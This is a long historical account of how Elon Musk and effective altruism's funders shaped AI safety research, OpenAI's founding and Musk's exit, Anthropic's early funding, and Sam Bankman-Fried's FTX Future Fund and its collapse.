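A month after the grants, Musk appeared at EA Global, the movement's own conference, which ran from July 31 to August 2 at Google's campus in Mountain View, California. More than 800 people applied and over 400 came, compared with 60 at the first such gathering in 2013.

Musk sat on a panel about AI on August 1 with Bostrom, Russell and Soares. The moderator had invited questions in advance in *Effective Altruism Global SF panel on AI*. One respondent asked whether AI safety needed money or researchers more. Another suggested that Musk slow down the chip industry by hiring its researchers to work on batteries and rockets, but admitted that the effect would wear off once higher wages drew more students into the field.

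HuffPost reported that Musk told the audience AI was the biggest existential risk he could see, "by a fairly significant margin", and that AI researchers were racing to create superintelligence "without wondering what's going to happen if they succeed". In January he had praised leading researchers for taking safety seriously, so either he had come to think less of them or he thought signing a letter had not changed how they worked. Russell ended the panel by saying that AI researchers should take it for granted that their systems are supposed to benefit humanity, just as doctors take it for granted that their work is supposed to heal people.

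The organisers scheduled nothing else during Musk's panel because they expected everyone to want to see him. People had to stand in both the main room and the overflow room. The conference also had talks on poverty, farm animals and careers, and the head of Google's charitable arm spoke about its giving just before Musk's panel, but these talks drew much less attention. Jeff Kaufman, who spoke in favour of work on global poverty, writes in *Why Global Poverty?* (2015) that he had expected to join a panel, learned two hours beforehand that he had to give a whole talk, and skipped lunch to write it.

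### The Vox report and the replies

HuffPost's reporter loved the conference and compared it to arriving home. Dylan Matthews, a journalist who sympathised with effective altruism and had often written favourably about it, left uneasy. In Vox's *I spent a weekend at Google talking with nerds about charity* (2015), published on August 10, he credited the movement with saving lives and taking the suffering of farm animals seriously, but he thought it was too white, too male and too dominated by the technology industry. He feared that it was turning from global poverty to AI because its members were the sort of people who find computers interesting. Several people he met had called global poverty a "rounding error" compared with AI.

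That phrase came from arithmetic about future people. About 108 billion people have ever lived. If humanity lasts another 50 million years at current rates, the total will reach about 3 quadrillion, and the people who have lived so far will make up 0.0036% of it. Bostrom's estimate, which allows for space travel and for minds running on computers, is 10^52 future lives. When Matthews objected that nobody knew whether donations reduced the risk from AI, people told him that even a tiny chance that they did would be worth more than ending poverty. He replied that "you could use this logic to defend just about anything", in a passage that Matt Ball reprinted in *My expected value is bigger than yours (from Vox)* (2021).

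Matthews illustrated the problem with the example of a $1,000 donation to MIRI. If the donation lowers the risk of extinction by 1 in 10^17, it saves 10^35 expected lives. If it lowers the risk by about 1 in 10^66, it saves practically none. He had no faith that anyone could tell these two cases apart.

In *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015), on his blog Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander replied that people can easily tell such tiny probabilities apart, because nothing anyone cares about has a probability as low as 1 in 10^66. To show how small that number is, he imagined an AI researcher about to switch on a dangerous machine. A tornado carries the researcher off, a meteorite hits him, terrorists blow up the building he lands on, and a newspaper then reports that Trump and Sanders have tied in the presidential election and that the researcher has won the lottery for the second time in a row. Alexander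 multiplied rough odds for each event and got 1 in 10^65, ten times the probability Matthews had treated as reasonable.

Alexander won this exchange on the numbers. At $5,000 a life, $1,000 spent on bed nets saves a fifth of a life. With 10^52 lives at stake, giving the same $1,000 to MIRI saves more lives in expectation unless its chance of preventing extinction is below about 1 in 10^52, and hardly anyone could defend a figure that low. But this also supports Matthews's complaint, because if MIRI comes out ahead at every believable probability, no evidence about its work could change the result, and a much worse organisation would pass the same test.

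Ryan Carey argued in *A response to Matthews on AI Risk* (2015) that the case for AI safety did not depend on such tiny probabilities. He noted that Yudkowsky had devised Pascal's mugging as a puzzle rather than as advice. He also quoted a comparison with election campaigns. A volunteer in an American presidential race has perhaps a 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10 million chance of swinging the result, yet nobody thinks volunteers are foolish. MIRI likewise called it a misconception that its cause was a bet on an unlikely catastrophe. But another attendee confirmed in the comments that people at the conference had argued the way Matthews described. His report was accurate, though the conversations in it did not include the best case for AI safety.

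Carey also rejected the charge of self-interest. Critics call people who worry about AI uninformed if they are not computer scientists and self-serving if they are. *No, CS majors didn't delude themselves…* adds that the first people to hold the view were mostly mathematicians, philosophers and people who worked across several subjects. Self-interest is therefore a weak explanation for how the concern began. It fits the Bay Area of 2015 better, where many committed members worked in technology and the audience leaned heavily towards AI.

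Michelle Hutchinson and a colleague, both on the staff of the Centre for Effective Altruism, conceded more. *Effective altruism is a big tent* said that dismissing the suffering of poor people was "not defensible", and that members focused on AI were a minority. It accepted that the movement could be self-congratulatory and should become more diverse, but defended cause prioritisation even when it led to unexpected conclusions. Some members thought Matthews was right that the movement was pushing poverty aside. The same team held another EA Global in Oxford later that month, and one participant who cared little about AI at the time remembered no such trouble there. Musk's presence at the earlier conference and its location probably explain much of what Matthews saw.

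Other outlets attributed the views of some attendees to the whole movement. Boing Boing (2015) reported that computer scientists had apparently led effective altruism to rank a coming AI uprising far above every other humanitarian cause. The movement's donations did not reflect that ranking. According to HuffPost, it directed $28 million to GiveWell's recommended charities in 2014 alone, four times what FLI had promised its 37 teams for up to three years. Matthews was right about the movement's direction, though, since Open Philanthropy made AI a major priority in 2016.

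### What the gift changed

MIRI took in $1.24 million in 2014, and the Future of Humanity Institute had a budget of about $1 million in 2013, so Musk's $10 million pledge was more than four times the combined yearly income of the field's two best-known organisations. The money was spread over three years and 37 teams, and the average project got around $60,000 a year, which Open Philanthropy noted was less than it would expect a single graduate student to cost. By 2016 Open Philanthropy was making grants on a similar scale by itself. *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence* reports that Open Philanthropy gave $5.5 million to start Russell's research centre at Berkeley, nearly as much as Musk had contributed to all 37 projects.

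It is harder to tell whether the gift made AI safety respectable. Conn (2015), in *The AI Wars*, wrote for FLI that few AI researchers worried about safety at the start of 2015 and that this "changed quickly". FLI was praising its own work that year, but some independent evidence supports the claim. By April 2017 the grantees had produced 43 peer-reviewed papers and organised or taken part in 87 workshops. One workshop was at a leading machine learning conference, where people who had never read Bostrom would come across the subject. Open Philanthropy's staff believed the programme had made AI safety research look more legitimate, though they would not guess by how much.

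They also found signs of relabelling, and had grown more worried about researchers who described their existing work as safety research to win a grant and then carried on as before. Another eight grants went to people or groups within effective altruism who would probably have done something similar anyway. The number of papers and workshops therefore overstates how many people had changed what they worked on.

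The letter may have had more effect than the money. An official at the National Science Foundation, which funds much of American academic research, contacted Russell partly because of the letter, and the foundation then put similar language about safety into one of its own calls for proposals. Musk said that the signatures had prompted his gift, so AI safety had gained some respectability before the $10 million. The grants gave researchers who had signed a reason to work on safety, and funding that did not require them to join MIRI or agree with Yudkowsky. Two years later, FLI held a larger private conference at Asilomar in California that drew prominent AI researchers who publicly doubted that superintelligence was a danger.

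## Musk, the movement's funders and the AI companies, 2015–2021

In August 2015 Musk complained at EA Global that researchers were racing to create superintelligence. By then he had been discussing for two months whether to join them. On May 25 Sam Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, had emailed him that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". Altman suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" under some kind of nonprofit, and Musk replied that this was "probably worth a conversation". *OpenAI Email Archives*, a LessWrong collection of emails that became public through Musk's later lawsuit, includes the exchange. Altman's email suggests that he proposed OpenAI, although Musk testified in 2026 that it was originally his own concept (Quartz, 2026).

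### The founding of OpenAI

Google bought DeepMind, then the leading AI laboratory, in 2014. Musk distrusted Google's co-founder Larry Page, and later said that OpenAI existed because Page did not take AI safety seriously enough. According to a New York Times account quoted by one of the archive's readers, the two men argued at a party about whether machines would replace people, and Page called Musk a "specieist" for siding with humans. In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be very bad news if DeepMind won.

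In June 2015 Altman sent Musk a fuller plan. The new laboratory would try to build the first general AI, with safety as "a first-class requirement", and five people would decide how to use the technology for the good of the world. Altman proposed himself, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune was already paying for much of effective altruism. Musk agreed to everything. But by November Altman was proposing a different board of himself, Musk and the researcher Ilya Sutskever, with two outsiders to be added later. Any technology that might endanger humanity would need the board's approval before release.

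OpenAI launched as a nonprofit on December 11, 2015, with Altman and Musk as co-chairs. In its founding statement, OpenAI (2015) said that human-level AI could do enormous good or enormous damage, and that nobody could predict when it would arrive. When it did, the world would need a leading laboratory that put a good outcome for everyone above its own interests. A nonprofit could do this because it had no shareholders to satisfy, and it could publish its research and share its patents. The founders also wanted AI to be an extension of individual human wills and to spread as widely as possible.

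These reasons were mostly about who would control AI, whereas Bostrom had asked whether anyone could control it. FLI, which was still distributing Musk's earlier gift, reprinted the statement the same day under the title *OpenAI Announced* (2015), but some people who worried about AI safety thought the emphasis on openness was dangerous. On January 2, 2016, a correspondent told Musk that open-sourcing AI might increase the risk to the world, and sent him Scott Alexander's essay "Should AI Be Open?". Sutskever told his colleagues that the essay argued that if AI improved very suddenly, and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help any unscrupulous person with enough hardware. He thought OpenAI should share less as it got closer to its goal, though sharing everything was useful for recruitment in the meantime. Musk replied "Yup," so three weeks after the launch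 OpenAI's leaders had privately accepted that its openness would be temporary.

### The pledged billion

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, had planned to raise $100 million. Musk told them to announce $1 billion to avoid sounding hopeless compared with Google and Facebook, and promised, "I will cover whatever anyone else doesn't provide." In its founding statement, OpenAI said that Musk, Altman, Brockman, Peter Thiel, the LinkedIn founder Reid Hoffman and several others had committed $1 billion, and that it expected to spend only "a tiny fraction" of this in the next few years.

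Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million, according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026). In its first public answer to his lawsuit, OpenAI (2024) said he had given less than $45 million and all other donors more than $90 million. So the nonprofit received roughly $135 million, less than a seventh of what its backers had pledged.

Musk did not cover the rest, but for a while he seems to have paid what OpenAI asked. Altman requested $20 million a year for three years in a February 2016 email reproduced in The Tech Emails Files. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI's lawyer, Musk gave $5 million a quarter, the same rate, until he stopped during an argument about the organisation's future. Even $38 million was nearly four times his gift to FLI, and it went to a single laboratory whose main work was making AI more capable.

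### Open Philanthropy's grant

The movement's largest funder, Open Philanthropy, made a similar move in March 2017. OpenAI had asked it to fund safety research, and Open Philanthropy offered a partnership instead. It would give $30 million over three years for OpenAI's general work, without taking any shares. Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board, visit about once a week, and oversee safety and governance with one other board member.

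Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) sets out the case for funding OpenAI. Its staff wanted to be close to any company that was trying to build transformative AI, was advancing the state of the art and employed top researchers. They thought only OpenAI and DeepMind clearly met all three criteria, though Vicarious, in which Musk had invested, possibly did too. They argued that safety researchers would need somewhere to work with advanced systems, and that a leading laboratory could offer them jobs and make their subject respectable. Such a laboratory would also influence policy if transformative AI suddenly seemed near.

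The size of the grant also depended on an argument about timing. Open Philanthropy thought that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over the outcome than organisations that worked only on reducing risk. It also thought nobody could plan well for events ten years away, so a relationship with OpenAI seemed better than a bet on one line of research because it would be useful in many possible futures. It was willing to pay a lot for a relatively small chance that the grant would have a very large effect.

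The grant was about 25 times what Open Philanthropy had contributed to FLI's competition. In a blog post, *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, Benjamin Hoffman (2017) wrote that it was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. He suspected that OpenAI did not much need the money and was really getting an endorsement as a safety organisation. Open Philanthropy's reasoning partly supports this, since its staff expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership. But they wanted to influence OpenAI's decisions as well as be associated with it, and a board seat does give a funder some influence.

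Open Philanthropy also published its conflicts of interest. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI, advised Open Philanthropy on technical questions and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Publishing these ties did not make the advice independent, and Open Philanthropy had relied heavily on its technical advisers when it chose OpenAI as a laboratory worth getting close to. Its staff also consulted other AI laboratories and safety organisations, and correctly judged that OpenAI would become important.

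### Why Musk left

By mid-2017 OpenAI's leaders thought they would need billions of dollars for computing power. That July, Musk told Brockman that a nonprofit had been the right structure early on but might not be any more. On August 11 an OpenAI program beat the world's best players in a one-on-one version of the video game Dota, and Musk called this "the triggering event" for OpenAI's next step.

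Over the next six weeks the founders negotiated the terms of a for-profit company. Musk wanted to be its chief executive, own more than half the shares and appoint four of the first seven board members. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control", but expected this to change quickly as the board grew to 12 or 16 people. On September 15 his wealth manager registered a company for the purpose, according to OpenAI's *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (2024).

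Brockman and Sutskever nearly accepted. On September 20 they wrote to Musk and Altman that they had been careless about what control of the company might mean for the world. They said that they and Musk all feared that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, could create an "AGI dictatorship", so it made no sense to design a company in which Musk could do the same. They also told Altman that they had not been able to fully trust his judgement. Musk answered nine minutes later that they could either start something of their own or continue OpenAI as a nonprofit, and that he would give no more money until they firmly committed to stay.

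Karnofsky did not like the for-profit plan either. Two days later Shivon Zilis, Musk's go-between with OpenAI, passed on Altman's report that Karnofsky was "irked" by it and might give much more if OpenAI stayed a nonprofit. Altman mentioned $100 million, but Karnofsky had not firmly committed to anything. The founders dropped the plan for the time being.

On January 31, 2018, Musk told OpenAI's leaders that the organization was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". He proposed folding it into Tesla, which could pay for the work, but they refused. He said goodbye to the staff on February 20.

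At the time, OpenAI said that Musk was leaving its board because Tesla was becoming more focused on AI, which might create a conflict of interest. *Elon Musk Is Leaving the Board of an AI Safety Group* (Huddleston, 2018) reported that Musk would keep advising and donating. The conflict was real, since Musk had already hired the researcher Andrej Karpathy away from OpenAI to work at Tesla, but OpenAI's statement left out the fight over control.

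OpenAI now gives that fight as the main reason Musk left. It says he could neither control OpenAI nor merge it with Tesla, and that he put its chance of success at zero. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports Altman's testimony that Musk had wanted control to pass to his children after his death. Altman also testified that Musk's departure raised morale among employees who disliked his "hardcore" style.

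Musk says he lost trust in his co-founders. Bloomberg Tax's *Musk Recounts Losing Trust in Motives of OpenAI’s Other Leaders* quotes his testimony that they really wanted a for-profit in which they held as many shares as possible. He described the 2017 talks as mere "brainstorming". According to PBS's *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings*, he also testified that new investors would have diluted his majority, as they had at Tesla, where he now owns around 15%.

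The documents support OpenAI's account of what Musk asked for, and six weeks of negotiation and a registered company were more than "brainstorming". The documents also support some of Musk's complaint about honesty. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) reproduces Brockman's private notes from November 2017, in which he wrote that "the true answer is that we want him out". He expected Musk to say, correctly, that the others had not been honest about still wanting a for-profit without him. OpenAI replies that Brockman and Sutskever never accepted Musk's terms and so broke no promise. According to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026), the jury found that Musk had sued too late, so it did not rule on the merits.

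There is little sign that Musk left OpenAI because he thought it was careless about safety. In the published parts of his emails from January and December 2018, he complained that it was too slow and had too little money to compete with Google. In the December email, he told its leaders to raise billions of dollars a year immediately "or forget it". He may have seen losing to Google as a danger in itself, since he had helped start OpenAI partly to prevent that.

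OpenAI announced new donors, including Jaan Tallinn, in the same week as Musk's departure. In March 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit company after all, controlled by the nonprofit and with a cap on investors' profits. Musk asked OpenAI to make clear that he had no financial interest in the new company.

### Anthropic

In 2021 a group of former OpenAI employees started a competitor, Anthropic. The group included Dario Amodei, who had been OpenAI's vice president of research, and Daniela Amodei, who had been its vice president of safety and policy. At least nine of their colleagues joined them, according to *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic* (AI Business, 2021).

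Tallinn led Anthropic's first large round of investment, which raised $124 million, nearly as much as OpenAI had collected in donations. Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, also invested. In its announcement, Anthropic said it would work on making large AI models more reliable, on tools for understanding how they work, and on using human feedback in developing and deploying them. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, led the next round, which raised $580 million in 2022. Anthropic again listed Tallinn among the investors.

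Tallinn and Moskovitz had now backed both OpenAI and Anthropic. Tallinn and Open Philanthropy had donated to OpenAI, but the two men were investors in Anthropic and stood to profit if it did well.

Anthropic's founders had known the movement's funders for years, and Dario Amodei had been advising Karnofsky since before OpenAI existed. Time magazine found that Anthropic's early staff and funders had deep ties to effective altruism, but Scribner notes that neither Dario nor Daniela Amodei has identified as an effective altruist.

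Someone can advise a grantmaker and share a house with its director without adopting its philosophy. The ties are good evidence of where Anthropic found its first money and many of its first employees, but weaker evidence of what its founders believe. Critics who call the company a product of the movement, however, are usually talking about the money and the people, so how the Amodeis label themselves is not a rebuttal.

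### Whether to build what you fear

The case for backing AI companies starts from Altman's claim that someone will build advanced AI anyway. If so, people who refuse to take part leave the work to others who worry less. A safety researcher outside the leading companies may also be unable to study the most capable systems and has little say in what happens to them.

OpenAI's early leaders discussed the danger seriously. In his reply to Musk's email of January 2018, Brockman wrote, "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies." He wanted OpenAI to put more effort into controlling AI, and said OpenAI would not destroy the world to win a close race. He also believed it was on course to solve safety, at least in outline, within three years. Three years later the problem was still unsolved, and OpenAI's vice president of safety and policy had left to help start a competitor.

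Critics say that the people who feared an AI race sped it up. Much in the emails supports this. On the day OpenAI launched, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to offer OpenAI's recruits much more money. The next day, OpenAI raised the founding team's salaries by $100,000 each. Two months later, Musk urged Brockman to pay whatever it took to hire the best people in the world, because otherwise "we will get whipped by Deepmind". One reader of the archive concluded that Musk had greatly intensified a race in which DeepMind previously had no real competition. That probably understates the competition DeepMind already faced, since Facebook and other parts of Google were also spending heavily on AI. But Musk and Altman had set out to give Google a competitor, which predictably increased competition.

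The charge is harder to prove against Open Philanthropy, because OpenAI was more than a year old when the grant arrived. Defenders argue that OpenAI would otherwise have turned to investors sooner, or asked its first donors for more of the promised billion. Critics reply that AI research is uncertain, and that a laboratory with more money can run more experiments and has a better chance of an impressive result before its funds run out.

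OpenAI's finances partly support the critics. In July 2017 Sutskever estimated that expanding from 600 specialised chips to 5,000 would cost at most $12 million, plus $5 million to $6 million to run them for a year. Open Philanthropy's $10 million a year would have covered more than half of that. OpenAI also could not depend on its first donors for the money. According to Brockman's notes, Musk said in November 2017 that he had supplied 70% of OpenAI's cash and that many of the people named on its website had given nothing. If he had given $38 million by then, everyone else had given about $16 million, most of it probably from Open Philanthropy's first payment. Musk had also stopped paying, and Reid Hoffman had stepped in to cover salaries.

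But Brockman also told Musk in January 2018 that there was a "very large appetite" among investors, so OpenAI could probably have replaced Open Philanthropy's money by becoming a for-profit company earlier. The grant let OpenAI remain a nonprofit for longer and may have sped up its research somewhat, but OpenAI would probably have survived without it.

Outsiders also cannot tell what Karnofsky achieved with the board seat. Open Philanthropy had planned to judge the partnership partly by whether it concretely changed what OpenAI did. Some defenders of the grant say that it did, but that confidentiality prevents anyone from describing those changes. In the one dispute where his view is on record, Karnofsky disliked the 2017 for-profit plan, and OpenAI adopted a modified version of it in 2019.

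## Musk's endorsement and the fall of FTX, 2022

By 2022 Musk had been out of OpenAI for four years and had no formal role in any of the movement's institutions. He still knew people in them, and that year newspapers and a court published details of his contacts with them. Sam Bankman-Fried, another billionaire, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, also became a celebrity that year. Bankman-Fried had chosen his career on an effective altruist's advice and had sat on the board of the Centre for Effective Altruism.

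### Igor Kurganov and Musk's giving

Igor Kurganov won more than $18 million as a professional poker player. He and other players founded Raising for Effective Giving, which recommends charities it considers highly cost-effective. He also advised the Forethought Foundation, a project of the Centre for Effective Altruism. Musk enlisted Kurganov to keep in touch with grantees and consider their proposals around the time Musk gave away $5.7 billion in late 2021.

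The Wall Street Journal published an account of the arrangement on July 16, 2022, and Prater (2022) summarised it the same day in *Elon Musk reportedly wanted to entrust his fortune to a 34-year-old*. Musk and Kurganov had talked late into the night about how Musk could use effective altruism in his giving. Musk gave Kurganov a job at his foundation, pledged him more than $5 billion for charitable use, and wanted him to take over giving away Musk's whole fortune, then about $230 billion. Jared Birchall, who ran Musk's family office, replied, "Elon, you can't." Kurganov never took control of the fortune, and by early June he had stopped advising Musk.

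Prater's headline focused on gambling and cannabis, and the article said that Kurganov had no experience in philanthropy, although he had spent years with Raising for Effective Giving. The Journal's story relied on accounts of private conversations, so it is weaker evidence than Musk's published emails and texts. If the story is right, Musk was interested enough in the movement's methods to consider putting one of its donors in charge of the world's largest private fortune. Kurganov's role ended quickly, and as far as is publicly known, Musk did not replace him with anyone from the movement.

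### MacAskill's messages

On March 29, 2022, William MacAskill texted Musk about a poll Musk had run on Twitter and free speech. MacAskill wrote that "my collaborator Sam Bankman-Fried" had been thinking for a while about buying Twitter and improving it for the world, and suggested that the two might work together. Musk asked whether Bankman-Fried had "huge amounts of money". MacAskill replied that Bankman-Fried was worth $24 billion and had said that he could easily contribute $1 billion to $3 billion, that up to $8 billion was feasible, and that up to $15 billion might be possible with outside financing.

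Musk asked MacAskill whether he vouched for Bankman-Fried. "Very much so!" MacAskill answered, adding that Bankman-Fried was very dedicated to making humanity's long-term future go well. Musk agreed to an introduction. MacAskill then sent Musk the launch announcement of Bankman-Fried's new charitable fund and put the two men in a group chat, telling them they shared interests in games, the very long-run future and buying Twitter.

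Little came of it. In April Michael Grimes, a banker at Morgan Stanley, told Musk that Bankman-Fried could invest $5 billion and would help build Twitter on a blockchain, the shared ledger that cryptocurrencies use. Musk gave the message a thumbs-down and said that a blockchain could not carry Twitter's traffic. He was willing to talk if he could avoid "a laborious blockchain debate", and he asked whether Bankman-Fried really had $3 billion available, which Grimes thought he did. Fortune (2022) described Musk as hesitant throughout.

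Musk tried to abandon the purchase that summer, Twitter sued him, and his texts became public in late September as part of the case. The texts are an incomplete record. Wachtell, Lipton, Rosen & Katz (2022), the law firm acting for Twitter, complained of "substantial gaps", including five days in May from which Musk had produced no texts. Musk and Bankman-Fried also spoke by phone after the introductions, according to Axios' *Inside Sam Bankman-Fried's flirtation with Elon Musk and Twitter* (2022), and Bankman-Fried then said he was no longer interested, although readers of the texts alone had concluded that Musk brushed him off.

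The messages show that MacAskill personally recommended Bankman-Fried and cited Bankman-Fried's concern for the future as a reason to trust him. They contain no sign that MacAskill knew anything was wrong at FTX, and the sums he quoted came from Bankman-Fried. They also do not show that the bid was a project of the effective altruism movement. Morgan Stanley approached more than 120 other possible investors for Musk, and most had nothing to do with the movement.

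In *Will MacAskill's role in connecting SBF to Elon Musk* (2022), a discussion on the EA Forum, members of the movement argued about the messages. Some thought MacAskill had merely put two acquaintances in touch, while others pointed out that he had named sums and vouched for Bankman-Fried's character. Several were troubled by the idea of putting money into Twitter, because Bankman-Fried had said he would give his fortune to good causes, and as much as $15 billion of it might have gone into a social network instead. One member defended the idea by listing things a thoughtful owner could do, such as letting users control what Twitter's algorithm showed them, and persuaded one of the critics that it could make sense. The critic reasoned that if Twitter made a profit, any improvement to public debate would cost the movement nothing.

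The defence of the idea is reasonable, but it does not extend to MacAskill's vouching for Bankman-Fried. Musk had asked directly about Bankman-Fried's character, and MacAskill answered without mentioning that former colleagues had warned him about it.

### "A close match for my philosophy"

MacAskill's second book, *What We Owe the Future*, came out in August 2022. In April he had announced preorders on Twitter and said that the book made the case for longtermism. On August 2 Musk (2022) shared that announcement and wrote, "Worth reading. This is a close match for my philosophy."

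The post is ten words long and does not mention effective altruism. Musk might have meant the book, since he may have had an early copy, or only the summary of longtermism in the announcement. Either way, he endorsed a view about the importance of the future, but did not say that he belonged to the movement or used its methods to give money. The post also does not establish how closely his views match the book's.

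Journalists soon stretched Musk's endorsement. The Conversation wrote that he had called "MacAskill's effective altruism" a close match for his philosophy, when he had been describing a book about the future rather than the whole movement, although the article also asked how close the match was. The New Republic's *The Heavy Price of Longtermism* called the endorsement "typically self-regarding" and gave it more weight than praise from the book's many other famous admirers. By the end of September, Fortune identified the book simply as "Musk-praised".

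Musk's post was a small part of the book's publicity, and the book would have been widely discussed without it. Scott Alexander's *Book Review*, on Astral Codex Ten, lists features in the New Yorker, the New York Times, the BBC, The Atlantic and several other outlets, as well as interviews with some of the best-known podcasters. Torres (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, says a whistleblower at a public relations firm revealed that wealthy backers had budgeted up to $10 million to promote the book. Torres is a fierce opponent of the movement, and the figure rests on this one source.

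### Earning to give

Bankman-Fried met MacAskill in 2013 while studying at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, according to TIME's March 2023 investigation, *Effective Altruist Leaders Were Repeatedly Warned About Sam Bankman-Fried*. MacAskill persuaded him that he could do the most good by taking a highly paid job in finance and giving the money away, which effective altruists call earning to give.

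The case for earning to give is that, at $5,500 per life saved, a trader who gives $550,000 a year to bed nets saves about 100 people a year, which hardly any aid worker could match. When people objected to working for a harmful company, MacAskill answered that someone else would otherwise take the job, do the same harm and probably give less away. Torres replies that this reasoning treats a person's integrity as worthless whenever the donations are large enough. The argument for earning to give also barely addresses what happens when a donor becomes so rich that charities depend on him, which gives them a reason not to look closely at how he makes his money.

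Bankman-Fried worked at the trading firm Jane Street before starting his own, Alameda Research, in the autumn of 2017. His co-founder, Tara Mac Aulay, had been chief executive of the Centre for Effective Altruism. They planned to donate half the profits, and they recruited mostly from the movement. "That was the pitch we gave people: this is an EA thing," the former Alameda engineer Naia Bouscal told TIME. Alameda's first funding also came from the movement's donors, including the former currency trader Luke Ding, who invested $6 million, and Jaan Tallinn, who lent it $110 million in cryptocurrency. Bankman-Fried founded FTX in 2019 while still running Alameda.

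### The Future Fund and Anthropic

In February 2022 the FTX Foundation launched the FTX Future Fund, which aimed to give between $100 million and $1 billion that year to projects to improve humanity's long-term prospects. Nick Beckstead, formerly of Open Philanthropy, ran it. EA Forum's *Future Fund* lists MacAskill among the fund's team of five.

The fund gave more than 100 people, called regrantors, budgets of $100,000 to a few million dollars each, and let them propose grants. Staff checked the proposals mainly for possible harm and conflicts of interest, and usually approved them within 72 hours. In one case they took less than 24 hours, so that a law student with an offer from a law firm could choose to work on preventing biological attacks instead. The fund also invited open applications, received over 1,700 in three weeks, and accepted 69.

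By late June the FTX Future Fund (2022) had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. AI received 76 of them, more than any other area, but these came to only $20 million. Work on pandemics and recovery from catastrophes received $30 million, and the effective altruism movement received $34 million. The AI grants included the following.

| Recipient | Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|
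| Ought | Elicit, a research assistant built on a language model | $5 million |
| Lionel Levine (Cornell) | Theory of how to align AI with human aims | $1.5 million |
| ML Safety Scholars | A nine-week summer course for up to 100 students | up to $490,000 |
| AI Impacts | Repeating a 2016 survey of AI experts | up to $250,000 |
| Trojan Detection Challenge | Prizes for spotting hidden triggers in neural networks | $50,000 |
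| Thomas Kwa | Research on AI safety | $37,500 |

Even so, $20 million in about four months was more than three times what Musk had paid for FLI's 37 projects over three years. Musk's money went mostly to university researchers, whereas the Future Fund had hoped that its open call would attract technology founders from outside the movement. It found that most of the good applications came from effective altruists or from people already working on the same problems. Its staff were more pleased with the regrantors, who had found many projects the staff would otherwise have missed, although more than half of the regrantors had not yet made any grants. One of the fund's smaller grants was $100,000 in prizes for the best criticism of effective altruism.

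FTX and its circle put far more money into Anthropic, supplying $500 million of the $580 million round that Bankman-Fried led. *Cryptocurrency Unsafe for AI* (2022), drawing on reporting by the New York Times, says FTX gave or promised more than $530 million for AI to over 70 organisations. The Anthropic stake made up about 94% of that, and the other 70 or so organisations shared about $30 million. The stake was an investment that FTX could hope to sell at a profit, and Anthropic would spend much of the money on building more capable AI. Counting it as philanthropy for AI safety makes Bankman-Fried look like a far larger donor to the field than he was.

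### The collapse

An exchange like FTX is supposed to keep its customers' deposits available to them. In early November 2022 the news site CoinDesk described a potential conflict of interest between FTX and Alameda, and customers rushed to withdraw their money. FTX had already spent, invested, given away or promised much of it. It filed for bankruptcy on November 11, with more than $8 billion of customers' money missing.

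By then everyone who worked at the Future Fund had resigned, citing possible "deception or dishonesty" at FTX, as *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried’s charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (Reynolds, 2022) reported that morning. Prosecutors alleged that from 2019 Bankman-Fried had used customers' money to pay for Alameda's trades, his own investments, political donations and gifts to charity. He pleaded not guilty, but a jury convicted him of fraud, and he is serving a 25-year sentence in federal prison.

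The charge about charity was painful for the fund's grantees, because the money they were living on might have belonged to FTX's customers. A bankruptcy court can also order people to return recent gifts so that creditors can share them. Grants paid after August 11, three months before the filing, were especially at risk of being reclaimed, and many recipients had to give them back. Anthropic was better protected than a charity because FTX had received shares for its $500 million, and those shares were still available to creditors.

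Some grantees gave up their funding. Eight days after the bankruptcy, the Topos Institute's *Statement on Topos and the FTX Foundation* (2022) announced that the institute, which had been planning a research retreat for January, had declined its funding. Others lost salaries they had changed careers for. Open Philanthropy invited applications from people affected by the collapse. Besides making separate grants to organisations, it spent $753,162 on helping individuals move to other work. That was less than 1% of the $160 million or more that the fund had awarded in under nine months, though much of the fund's money had already been paid out and spent.

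The larger loss was future funding. The fund had talked of giving up to $1 billion in 2022 alone, and people had started organisations and left jobs expecting the grants to continue.

### What the leaders had heard

After the collapse, MacAskill wrote that he did not know whether his "utter rage" at Bankman-Fried or his "self-hatred for falling for this deception" was stronger. Within days, Semafor's *Effective Altruism group debated Sam Bankman-Fried’s ethics in 2018* (2022) reported that people inside the movement had raised doubts about Bankman-Fried years earlier, and TIME's investigation gave the details.

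In April 2018, a few months after Alameda opened, four of its executives confronted Bankman-Fried in Berkeley. In a document prepared for the meeting, they accused him of gross negligence, misreporting numbers and failing to tell investors about poor results. They wrote that he would "lie, and distort the truth for his own gain". Bouscal recalled that the firm did not know how much money it had because it kept no clear record of its trades. The executives offered to buy Bankman-Fried out. He refused the next day, and they resigned along with about half of the firm's 30 employees.

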